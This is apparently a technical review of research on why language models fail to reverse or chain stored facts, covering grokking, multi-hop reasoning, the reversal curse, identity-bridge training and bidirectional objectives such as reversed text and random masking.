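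This account also explains why the network fails to chain unpractised facts, since storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers saves nothing if no training example uses it there. When Wang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights, it learned to chain these facts, though slowly. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how closely the late improvement depends on a new mechanism. In transformers that share weights across layers, the study found the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. It also found that a network can grok without using the circuit that is supposed to explain the improvement.

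Comparing two people's ages also takes two facts, but after long training the network could do this even for people who had never appeared in a training comparison. Wang and colleagues had trained it on the ages and similar attributes of invented people, and on comparisons between most of them. The network looked up both ages in parallel in the same lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. In a two-hop question, by contrast, the second lookup can't begin until the first has found the bridge entity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed at a similar comparison, perhaps because they learned the task through fine-tuning that adjusted only a small part of the network.

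### A case where weights did better than the prompt

Wang and colleagues then made the comparison task harder by leaving out some people's ages, so the network had to infer the answer from comparisons with other people. For instance, if X is younger than someone aged 30 and Y is older than someone aged 35, then X is younger than Y. After long training, the small network answered 99.3% of these questions correctly and had inferred most of the missing ages in the process.

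Gemini 1.5 Pro, with about 28,000 facts in its prompt, scored 28.7%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers. With only the facts closest to the two people, it scored 37.3% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 33.3%. Gemini did worse with chain of thought, mostly because it concluded that the facts were not enough to answer the question.

The result is an exception to the usual advantage of facts in context, but the conditions favored the small network. It was trained only on this one world, with hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The chat models had to search an unfamiliar list for one chain of facts, with no clue in the question about where to look. They also date from 2023 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

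### The price of each further hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the design to chains of three and four facts. They trained GPT-2-style networks on all the facts about an invented set of people (such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and on varying numbers of multi-hop questions, then tested them on new questions of the same length. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those they tried, that brought accuracy above 80%, with its share of all possible questions:

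| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

In the larger world, each additional hop multiplied the number of questions required by ten. It also multiplied the number of possible questions by twenty, so the required share fell. Yao and colleagues traced the growth in required questions to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they used a single relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for a four-hop task.

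When training started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, the network learned the four-hop task from 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. In staged training, the network first learned to find the early bridge entities and then built on that.

Networks that succeeded found the bridge entities one after another in successive layers, which suggests that longer chains need deeper networks. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound for the number of layers L needed for k hops:

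L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the network and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question, and the bound holds for the worst choice of relations. The bound is also very loose, and for a network with GPT-2 small's dimensions (d = 768, H = 12) at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so it does not limit four-hop questions in practice. The evidence that depth matters for short chains comes from the experiments.

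### Training on the answer or on every token

Wang and colleagues trained their networks to predict only the last token of each sentence, the answer, whereas a language model trains on every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested whether this difference affects how well networks chain unpractised facts.

In a sentence such as "a's mother's birthplace is c", the word after "a's mother's" could be any relation that the mother has, so even perfect knowledge of her would not reveal it. Training on every token still requires the network to predict that word, at the position where it should be working out who the mother is.

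Zhang and Chen built two separate sets of 500 entities, each set with 5,000 facts. The training data stated every fact individually but included two-hop sentences about only one set. The critical test asked two-hop questions about the other. A standard eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer and a third design never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly, whether they were trained on every token or only on the answer. Looped networks had succeeded in other studies, probably because they were trained on more two-hop examples. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 12.6 per fact, compared with two in Zhang and Chen's study.

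The researchers therefore designed a family of looped networks, called Baton, that apply the same four layers twice. Between passes, each network turns its prediction of the bridge entity into the vector that normally represents that entity's token. The second pass can then use the bridge entity like a word in the text, as a model using chain of thought can use a step it has written.

When Zhang and Chen trained one version, Baton-Q₀, on answers alone, it reached 99% on the critical test and stayed there. When they trained it on every token, its average accuracy over six runs rose to 78% and then fell to 49%, with final scores between 14% and 86%. In another version, Baton-H, the same internal state had to supply the bridge entity and predict the next relation word. It scored almost 100% when trained on answers alone and 0% when trained on every token. When they left that one prediction out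 of the training, accuracy rose to 93% but later fell to 6%.

An obvious suspect for the decline is that the network learns accidents of its training text. The text contains only some of the possible two-hop sentences, so certain relations happen to follow certain names more often than others. To test this, Zhang and Chen split the training signal for each token into three parts:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

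Here q is the network's prediction, and e assigns probability 1 to the token that actually came next. The distribution p_train gives the frequencies in the training text, and p_ref is the best prediction that treats all entities alike. The middle part pulls the network towards the accidental frequencies, and the last part is noise from single examples.

Removing the noise raised the final accuracy of Baton-Q₀ from 49% to 73%. Removing both the noise and the accidental frequencies gave 58%, so neither explains the whole decline. With both removed, accuracy stayed at 99–100% if the researchers also trained the model to predict only the answer in the two-hop sentences. The decline therefore came from training the model to predict the other words in those sentences, even without noise or accidental frequencies.

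Throughout the decline, the network could still recall every individual fact about the unpractised set and usually found the right bridge entity, but it lost the ability to look up the second fact from that entity. Zhang and Chen leave the reason open. The contrast was less sharp with another way of encoding word positions, because accuracy also fell somewhat with training on answers alone.

Networks trained on every token can still learn to chain facts. Yao and colleagues trained that way and reached 100%, but nearly all the facts in their test questions had already played the same role in training questions. Zhang and Chen's result concerns facts that had not, and it shows that a single score at the end of training can miss an ability the network had earlier.

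### From artificial worlds to large models

The thresholds in these experiments depend on their settings and do not carry over to other models. When Zhu and colleagues started from the pretrained GPT-2 small instead of random weights, accuracy in context on inverse relations was 20% after 10,000 groups, compared with 95% for the network trained from scratch. The pretrained model's accuracy passed 40% only between 30,000 and 50,000 groups. The researchers did not test whether the pretrained model could reverse facts stored in its weights, and most of their results come from single runs.

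Larger networks have not changed the main patterns so far, but the tests have not covered networks the size of current models, with hundreds of billions of weights. Wang and colleagues found that bigger networks learned in fewer steps but still failed on unpractised facts. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained GPT-2 models with up to 770 million weights had the same need for large amounts of data.

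These experiments also repeated their training data far more than is usual. Zhang and Chen trained their networks on 20,000 sentences for 3,000 passes, and Zhu and colleagues got the best results on their smallest data set after about 2,000 passes. A large model is trained on most of its pretraining text only a few times, so it may never reach the stage at which these small networks began to chain facts, or the stage at which they stopped chaining them.

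Real text is also less uniform than text from templates. It mentions some facts in many orders and combinations and others only once, so the same model may have trained on many examples of one chain and none of another. Wang and colleagues could compute φ for their text, but nobody can compute it for real text. But natural wording alone may not remove the limit. Zhang and Chen cite a 2026 study by Karmim and others in which models trained on natural-language biographies could chain facts only about entities that had already appeared in two-hop examples.

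## The mathematics of why next-token training stores one direction

For a training sentence "A r B", such as "Plato taught Aristotle", next-token training lowers the loss

L = −log p(A) − log p(r | A) − log p(B | A, r)

The network learns the fact from the last term, which falls only when B becomes more probable after "A r". No term contains p(A | B, r⁻¹), the probability of A after B and the inverse relation, so the loss is the same whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.001. Some other training objectives include such a term.

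The loss has no term for the question "Who did Plato teach?" either, but models often answer such rewordings correctly. An explanation therefore also has to show which networks training tends to find among the many that have a low loss.

### The reverse answer in a perfect model

In one sense, a network that predicts forward sentences perfectly already contains the reverse answer. By Bayes' rule,

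p(A | r, B) = p(A) · p(r | A) · p(B | A, r) / Σ p(A′) · p(r | A′) · p(B | A′, r)

where the sum runs over every candidate A′. Everything on the right is a forward prediction.

Suppose that 1,000 names are equally likely to open a sentence and that "taught" always follows. After "Plato taught", the network gives Aristotle a probability of 0.95. With any of the other 999 names in place of Plato, that probability is about 0.00005.

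| Possible teacher | Probability of opening the sentence | Probability of Aristotle after "taught" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 |
| Each other name | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 |
| All 999 other names together | 0.999 | | 0.00005 |

The probability that Plato is the teacher is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00005), or 95%. Calculating this takes 1,000 forward predictions, one for each possible teacher, while answering the forward question takes one. To answer "Who taught Aristotle?" directly, the network would have to make all these comparisons internally or store a link from Aristotle to Plato, and training on the forward sentence doesn't reward either.

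A multiple-choice question with four names requires only four comparisons, which fits the finding that fine-tuned models can choose a name they cannot recall. If the sentence is in the prompt, the network can find "Aristotle" there and read the name before it.

The reverse answer is also sensitive to small forward errors. If the network gave Aristotle a probability of 0.001 after each of the other names, Plato's share would fall from 95% to 49%. A single very common name can also change the answer. If one name opens sentences 50 times as often as Plato's and the network gives Aristotle a probability of 0.02 after it, that name becomes the more likely teacher, because 50 × 0.02 is more than 0.95.

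Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sentence ending in "taught Aristotle" began with "Plato", but not the next-token probability after "Aristotle was taught by". If the training text never contains that phrase, even a perfect model of the text could continue it in any way.

### A table of weights

The simplest model that shows the asymmetry is a table with one weight W[x, y] for each ordered pair of tokens. Leaving out the relation word, the probability of y after x is

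p(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σ exp(W[x, v])

with the sum over all tokens v. A step of gradient descent on the example A → B, with learning rate η, makes these changes:

- W[A, B] increases by η(1 − p(B | A)).
- W[A, y] decreases by η p(y | A) for every other token y.
- All other rows stay the same.

The reverse weight W[B, A] is in row B, so the step does not change it. With 1,000 tokens and all weights at zero, p(B | A) and p(A | B) both start at 0.001. Once training has raised W[A, B] to 11.5 above the other weights in its row, p(B | A) is 0.99, but p(A | B) is still 0.001.

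The same table shows why learning A → B and B → C does not teach A → C. With only three tokens, weights starting at zero and η = 1, one step on each fact gives:

| Current token | Weight for A next | Weight for B next | Weight for C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| B | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of C after A has fallen from 33% to 21%. Training on A → B lowered every alternative to B in row A, including C, and training on B → C changed only row B. Chain of thought can succeed with the same weights because, if the model writes B as an intermediate step, row B applies and makes C the most probable next token.

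Forcing the table to be symmetric, with W[x, y] = W[y, x], would make it learn reversals, including bad ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that a symmetric loss could teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

### From the table to a transformer

Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that two simplified language models behave much like this table. In the first, each token has a fixed random vector, and the score for y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. If the vectors were one-hot (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), Θ would be exactly the table above.

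Random vectors overlap slightly, so training in one direction can affect the other. For unit vectors with cosine similarity c, an early training step changes the reverse score by roughly c² times as much as the forward score. With c = 0.1, that is about 1%. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal and c is close to zero. The theorem compares the reversal loss with the training loss after a training time t:

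L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

The exponent ε can be small if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, if training cut the forward loss to a millionth of its initial value, the reversal loss would still be at least 87% of its initial value. The result holds even if the training set gives all the other pairs in both orders. It also covers fine-tuning if the pretrained model initially assigns roughly chance probabilities to the new pairs.

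The second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences such as "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows are relation words. As training continues, the probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of an unseen reversal never exceeds 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every entity is a single token with its own row of weights.
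- The weights start at zero, and each training step uses one example.
- The vocabulary is much larger than 100 tokens, and the learning rate is in a set range.
- Training acts directly on one combined table instead of the separate matrices of a real transformer.
- The last token of the prompt does not attend to itself.

The last assumption makes the theorem about two-hop questions weaker than it looks. In a three-token sentence, the last token of the prompt is the relation word, so the prediction depends only on the first entity. The model must therefore give the same answer to "A directly implies" and "A indirectly implies". Once it has learned to complete the first with B, it cannot complete the second with C, whatever else it has learned.

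The reversal theorem does not have this problem, because it assumes only that B never starts a training sentence. But learning cannot transfer between entities, because each has a separate row. Training on other pairs in both orders changes only other rows, so it cannot help.

To check that the result does not depend on these simplifications, Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 24 layers on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. Averaged over ten runs, the networks did no better than random guessing on the missing reversals. In a two-hop test, training included the conclusions of 140 chains but left out those of 60 others, and the networks failed to infer the missing conclusions. Both failures persisted with 12 to 48 layers, vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens, and names of one to three tokens.

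The networks did complete new chains when all three entities in a chain shared a token, as in "A 7", "B 7" and "C 7". This is consistent with the proof, in which separate rows are important, but a network can also solve that task by copying the shared number. The test of reversal in context has a similar weakness, because the prompt states "A R B" before asking for the inverse and the right answer is always the prompt's first token.

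### How training can fill in a missing link

In a real transformer, the step that turns attended tokens into output scores uses two matrices, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. Theorists often train a single matrix W = W_O W_Vᵀ instead, because it can represent the same functions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this simplification can change what the model infers.

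The training set includes facts such as "Alice lives in Paris" for everyone, but implications such as "Alice speaks French" for only some people. The test is whether the model infers that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French.

Many weight matrices fit such a training set, and the loss continues to fall if all the scores grow in proportion. What matters is the direction in which the weights grow. With small enough steps, gradient descent tends towards weights that keep each right answer ahead of every wrong one by a margin of at least 1 while making a certain norm, or measure of size, as small as possible. For a single merged matrix, this is the Frobenius norm:

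‖W‖_F = √(sum of all squared entries)

For separate matrices it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The two cases differ because the size that training keeps small is now that of the factors:

‖W‖⋆ = minimum of ½(‖W_O‖_F² + ‖W_V‖_F²) over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

A low nuclear norm favours matrices built from a few shared patterns. A made-up example with two people shows the effect, where x is the missing link from Raul to French:

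| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the merged matrix leaves the link at 0. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so separate matrices set the link to 1. The actual constraints apply to differences between scores, but they have the same effect.

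Huang and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, the merged matrix gives the right implication no advantage over other implications. With separate matrices, its margin over the others is at least √(m_train / m_test), capped at 1, where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per fact with and without a stated implication. One person with a stated implication for every three without guarantees a margin of at least about 0.58. In an experiment with those proportions and 20 facts, both models fitted the training data perfectly, but only the model with separate matrices made the right inferences.

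The calculation is the same whether or not the two facts have anything to do with each other. If the training data says that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model will infer that Raul codes in Java too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on both kinds of pairing. They scored the models by mean rank, as Feng and colleagues did, but with ten candidate answers, so random order gives 4.5:

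| Fact and implication | Mean rank of the expected answer, range over five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00–0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19–4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15–3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82–1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17–1.28 |

The models also made spurious inferences, but less consistently. Half of the ten candidates were the wrong kind of answer, such as professions when the question asked for a colour. A model that ranked the colours first, but in random order, would get an average rank of 2, so the scores near 1.8 are weak evidence that a model had learned the pairing. The better results for real languages may also come partly from what the models learned in pretraining.

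"Hallucinations" is a somewhat harsh term for the false inferences, because every training example for a city supported the pairing. But the result shows that training can connect facts without the model representing why they go together.

### Why this does not reverse a fact

Separate matrices don't remove the reversal curse by themselves. Ma and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", gives the right answer to a reverse question exactly the same score as the other candidates of its kind.

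They then add statements that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call the identity bridge. By the theorem, the correct reverse answer then has a positive margin over every other entity.

The weight matrix for two couples, Alice and Bob and Clara and David, shows what changes. Each column is an input token, and each row is a possible answer. The "wife" vector is the negative of the "husband" vector, so its column is the "husband" column with the signs changed. Training on forward facts alone gives:

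| Answer | Alice | Clara | Bob | David | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Clara | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bob | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| David | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

To score the answers to a question, the model adds the columns for the question's tokens. For Alice's husband, Bob gets 0.58 + 0.17 = 0.75 and everyone else gets −0.25. For Bob's wife, the model subtracts the "husband" column from Bob's. Alice and Clara both get 0.17 and the two men get −0.17, so the scores favor the women but don't distinguish between them. The block that should hold the reverse facts, with husbands as inputs and wives as answers, contains only zeros.

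With the identity statements added, the solution becomes:

| Answer | Alice | Clara | Bob | David | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Clara | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| David | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

For Bob's wife, the scores are now 0.86 for Alice, 0.42 for Clara, −0.14 for Bob and −1.14 for David. The first matrix follows from the solution in Ma and colleagues' proof. The second is a numerical solution of their minimisation problem for two couples. For that problem, the paper proves only that the margin is positive.

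The reason is the same as for Alice and Raul in Paris. The difference between a block's weight for the right person and its weight for the wrong one is 1 from Alice to herself, from Alice to Bob and from Bob to himself. Training requires these three differences, and minimizing the nuclear norm then raises the fourth, from Bob to Alice, to 0.44. Without the identity statements, training requires only the difference from Alice to Bob, and filling in the others would increase the norm.

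Ma and colleagues also trained this one-layer model on ten pairs. Without the identity statements, its performance on reversals stayed at its starting level, but with them it answered every reversal correctly.

### What the proofs take for granted

The second matrix depends on the strong assumption that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealisation of pretraining, since word vectors often represent relations as directions. But the assumption means the model already encodes that the two relations are inverses before training starts.

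Suppose instead that "wife" had an unrelated vector that training had never used. The scores would then depend only on Bob's column. Alice would still score higher than Clara, but Bob would score highest, at 0.86, and the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The identity statements create the link from Bob to Alice, but it is strong enough to determine the answer only because of the opposite vectors.

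The proofs also fix attention so that the entity and the relation word always have equal weight. This is reasonable for a two-token prompt, but a real model has to learn which words matter in a longer sentence. The proofs further assume that the network has only one layer and that every entity is a single token with a vector orthogonal to the others.

Training also may not reach the minimum that the theorems describe. For separate matrices, the theory guarantees only that gradient descent approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, which need not be the true minimum. Ma and colleagues also assume that the minimum is unique. The results describe the limit of very long training, whereas people stop fine-tuning after a finite number of steps.

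### The experiment on a pretrained model

To test the method on a real language model, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights. They made up 100 husband–wife pairs and 100 parent–child pairs by matching ordinary names at random. For each couple, the successful training set contained three kinds of question and answer:

| Question | Answer | Copies |
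|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?", which the training set did not contain. This recipe raised accuracy from near zero to about 50% in both tasks, though Ma and colleagues give 40% in their conference abstract. In the husband–wife task, accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% as the researchers varied weight decay.

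The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, around 50% for two-token names and about 10% for three-token names. The theory covers only single tokens, so this drop is a reason to be cautious about applying it to longer names and descriptions.

When the training set used the plain identity statement "The name of Alice is Alice" instead of "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the model never learned the reversals. In about 60% of cases it answered that Bob's wife was Bob, the same error that the one-layer model makes without opposite relation vectors. Even with the successful wording, the model first learned to copy the name in the question and only later began to name the right wife.

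The two wordings are equivalent in the theory, because both lead to the same minimisation problem in the one-layer model. Ma and colleagues show that the reversal task can be rewritten as the kind of inference that Huang and colleagues studied. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" become two subjects with the same name, Bob. The training data also includes the fact that the first subject's wife is Alice, so the model can infer that the second subject's wife is Alice too. Only one version works in Llama, so the theorem does not fully explain the experiment.

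### Whether the added statements contain the reverse fact

Ma and colleagues say the identity bridge adds no information about how the entities are related. This is true of "The name of Alice is Alice", which would still be true if Alice were married to someone else. It is also true, in a logical sense, of "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". If each person has one spouse, the statement holds for every married woman and does not reveal whom Alice married.

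As training data, however, the second statement does much more. It requires the model to produce "Alice" after a phrase that refers to Bob and contains the word "wife". The forward question trains the model to connect the same phrase, "Alice's husband", with Bob. If the network represents "Alice's husband" in the same way as "Bob", the statement trains the probability that was missing from the original loss:

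p(Alice | Bob, wife)

The training set contains a worked example of the reverse relation for every couple in the test, but it describes Bob as Alice's husband instead of naming him. The data never states "Bob's wife is Alice", so the model still has to use the fact that Alice's husband is Bob to replace the description with the name. But the result does not show that the model learned a general reversal rule and applied it to facts that appeared only in the forward direction.

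A more demanding test would include the "wife of Alice's husband" statements for only half of the couples and ask reverse questions about the other half. If accuracy stayed high for the second half, the model would have learned a general rule from the statements. If it fell to zero, each statement would have added only its own reverse fact. In practice, the recipe takes as much work as writing out the reversals, because someone must know the inverse relation and write a statement for each fact.

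### Identity statements for two-hop questions

The identity bridge comes from work on two-hop questions. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) train models on single facts a → b and b → c and test whether the models can get from a to c. They add the statement b → b to address the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected between b as an answer and b as an input. Other researchers have proposed a similar mismatch as the cause of the reversal curse.

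For a one-layer transformer with fixed, equal attention, they prove that this statement gives the right two-hop answer a positive margin when there are many entities, and that without it the margin is negative. The pattern is again three known links and one missing link:

| Input | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | x |
| b | 1 | 1 |

Training supplies a → b, b → c and b → b, and minimizing the nuclear norm fills in a → c. If b → b is also missing, leaving both missing entries at zero gives the same norm as filling them in, so minimizing the norm no longer favours the inference in this small example. The theorem uses the remaining constraints to show that the model then fails to make the inference.

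The model has therefore learned a direct link from a to c, without looking up b in between. This link works only if each starting entity has a single answer. Suppose Russ's spouse and boss were born in different cities. The model adds up a score for each token, so "Russ" contributes the same amount to a given city's score in both questions. The amount that "spouse" or "boss" contributes to that city's score is also the same for every person. In general, such a model cannot give the right city for both relations for every person.

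The experiments match this prediction. With one possible first relation, models in the style of Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma had nearly perfect accuracy on two-hop questions that were absent from training. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations increased to nine. The accuracy of GPT-2 and the one-layer model declined together. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay improved GPT-2's accuracy and made its internal state after the first hop more similar to its state for the bridge entity, which suggests that deeper networks can do more than use the direct link.

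Lin, Chen and Xu also removed the identity statements for some bridge entities. Accuracy closely followed the share of statements that remained, so the benefit did not spread to bridge entities without their own statement. If the reversal method works the same way, it will need a statement for every fact.

They also found signs of the same direct link in pretrained models. They fine-tuned models on single facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as asking where a novel was born instead of where its author was born. For two-hop questions that the model had learned to answer, the right city became more probable even with this incomplete prompt. That would be less likely if the model had to find the author first.

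Lin, Chen and Xu suggest that pretraining already supplies a form of identity bridge by teaching models to repeat a word they have just read. That ability cannot be enough on its own, because the chat models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could repeat a name but still failed to chain invented facts from separate documents without writing out the steps.

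## Training objectives that predict in both directions

The reversal curse may arise because next-token training never requires a model to predict the source from the target. If so, an objective that does require it should make reversals work, and removing that requirement should make them fail again. Several groups have tried adding the requirement since 2023, and Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried removing it.

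### One sentence, seven ways to train on it

The table shows each method applied to the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time". A blank stands for hidden words, and a slash stands for a marker between segments.

| Method | What the model sees | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | "Daphne Barrington directed" | "A Journey Through Time" |
| Word reversal | "Time Through Journey A directed" | "Barrington Daphne" |
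| Entity-preserving reversal | "A Journey Through Time directed" | "Daphne Barrington" |
| Random-segment reversal | "Through Time / directed A Journey /" | "Daphne Barrington" |
| Blank infilling | "___ directed A Journey Through Time" | "Daphne Barrington" |
| Masking at a random rate | "___ ___ directed ___ Journey ___ Time" | All four hidden words |
| Masked fine-tuning | "___ ___ directed A Journey Through Time", as a preface | The whole sentence, from its first word |

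Every method except the first makes the model predict Daphne's name from all or part of the title. The three kinds of reversal change only the training text, and the model still predicts each token from the earlier ones. Masked fine-tuning, which Pan and others proposed in 2025, also works with an ordinary left-to-right model. The copy with blanks comes first, so the model has already read the title when it predicts the name. Blank infilling and random masking need attention to later words as well as earlier ones.

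### Reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. They compare the reversed text to a second language that the model learns alongside the first.

How well training on reversed text works depends on the size of the pieces whose order is reversed. In one test, the researchers paired random code names and trained on half of the pairs in both directions and the other half in only one. Without reversed text, accuracy on the missing reversals was 0%. Reversing the order of the words raised it to 95.8% when the names had two words, but only to 2.0% when they had five. Word reversal also reverses the words within each name, so the model learns to write names backwards and then has to put their words back in order. Keeping the names intact gave 100% at every name length,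 as did reversing the order of random segments that could be as long as a name.

The same dependence appears within a single name in tests on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where the question lists six attributes and asks who the person is. After entity-preserving reversal, the model gave the full name 99.0% of the time but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. After word reversal, it gave the last name 99.3% of the time and the full name 0% of the time. A name is a sequence of words, and a model that has learned to begin it with the first word cannot begin with the last. No kind of reversal let the model name a person from the birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other attributes, so the model learns to predict it from the whole set.

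Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on invented celebrities. They counted an answer as correct if the right name or description appeared anywhere in its first 64 tokens:

| Fine-tuning text | Name first: trained order | Name first: reverse | Description first: trained order | Description first: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 80.3% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
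| With entity-preserving reversal | 79.0% | 89.7% | 99.7% | 6.0% |
| With random-segment reversal | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Performance in the trained order fell by at most two percentage points. Entity-preserving reversal failed to teach the model descriptions, probably because it keeps names whole but reverses the order of the words in a description.

The gains were much smaller in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of forward text, and others on half of that text in both directions. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts to name the celebrity, the forward model succeeded 3.9% of the time. The best reverse-trained model, which used word reversal for most texts and entity-preserving reversal for 5% of them, succeeded 10.4% of the time. This model averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4%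 for the forward model and 48.8% for a model trained with random segments reversed. Reverse training therefore slightly reduces general ability when computing power is fixed. It does not when the amount of text is fixed, since a model trained on the same half of the text in the forward direction alone averaged 47.5%.

### Filling in blanks

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of the training objective better, because it keeps the training facts the same and adds no reversed text. GLM models are pretrained to fill in blanks but also support next-token prediction. Lv, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GLM both ways on the name-first sentences of Berglund and colleagues.

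| Model | Objective | Trained order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |

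BICO fine-tunes Llama with a similar objective. During fine-tuning, each token can also attend to later tokens, and the model treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind, a relative position that occurred in pretraining. The method hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. About half of the training steps still use ordinary next-token prediction, and at test time the model processes text from left to right as usual.

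GLM's reverse accuracy rose from zero to at least 74% when the objective changed but the starting weights and sentences stayed the same. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction contributes to the failure. But neither method worked for sentences with the description first. BICO made the right description more probable, but the model still didn't give it as the answer. Lv and colleagues suspect that the models learned in pretraining that many descriptions can follow one name. BICO also did little for backward reasoning in general. A Llama model trained with BICO on arithmetic word problems solved 6.5% of problems that gave the answer and asked for a missing number, compared with 5.3% after next-token training.

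### Predicting any part from any other

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat reversal as one case of a wider problem. The probability of a two-token text breaks down in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B)

For true probabilities the two products are equal. A network that has trained only on the first can still get the second wrong, and this mismatch is what they call the factorization curse. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders, and next-token training uses one of them. Averaging the loss over both orders of a two-token text gives

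L = −½ [log p(A) + log p(B) + log p(B | A) + log p(A | B)]

whose last term is the one that ordinary training lacks. For longer texts, hiding a random share of the tokens and predicting them from the rest has the same effect, provided that the share itself varies between 0 and 1.

BERT, an early masked language model, instead hides a fixed 15% of tokens. At that rate, all five tokens of a five-token name are hidden in about one example in 13,000. In the other examples, the visible part of the name makes the rest easy to predict. When the rate varies uniformly from 0 to 100%, all five are hidden in one example in six.

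The random rate made a large difference in models that Kitouni and colleagues trained from scratch. Each cell gives accuracy in the trained order, then in reverse:

| Test | Next token | Fixed masking rate | Random masking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of code names | 100% / 0% | 21% / 22% | 100% / 100% |
| Name and birth date in biographies | 100% / 0% | At most 8% / 8% | 100% / 68% |
| Facts in Wikipedia passages | 14% / 4.3% | 3.4% / 2.7% | 11% / 7.9% |

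The 68% is for the birth-date question, on which training with every kind of reversed text had failed. Random masking sometimes leaves the birth date visible while hiding most of the other attributes, which may explain the difference, although Kitouni and colleagues' data also covered only a tenth as many people. On the code-name task, adapted from Golovneva and colleagues, they got 0% from reversing the order of single tokens. The earlier success of word reversal with two-word names may therefore depend on the set-up.

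A fixed masking rate can still work, since BICO also hides 15% of the tokens. BICO started from a pretrained model, and the celebrity data repeats each fact in thirty wordings, so even a rare masking pattern has many chances to occur.

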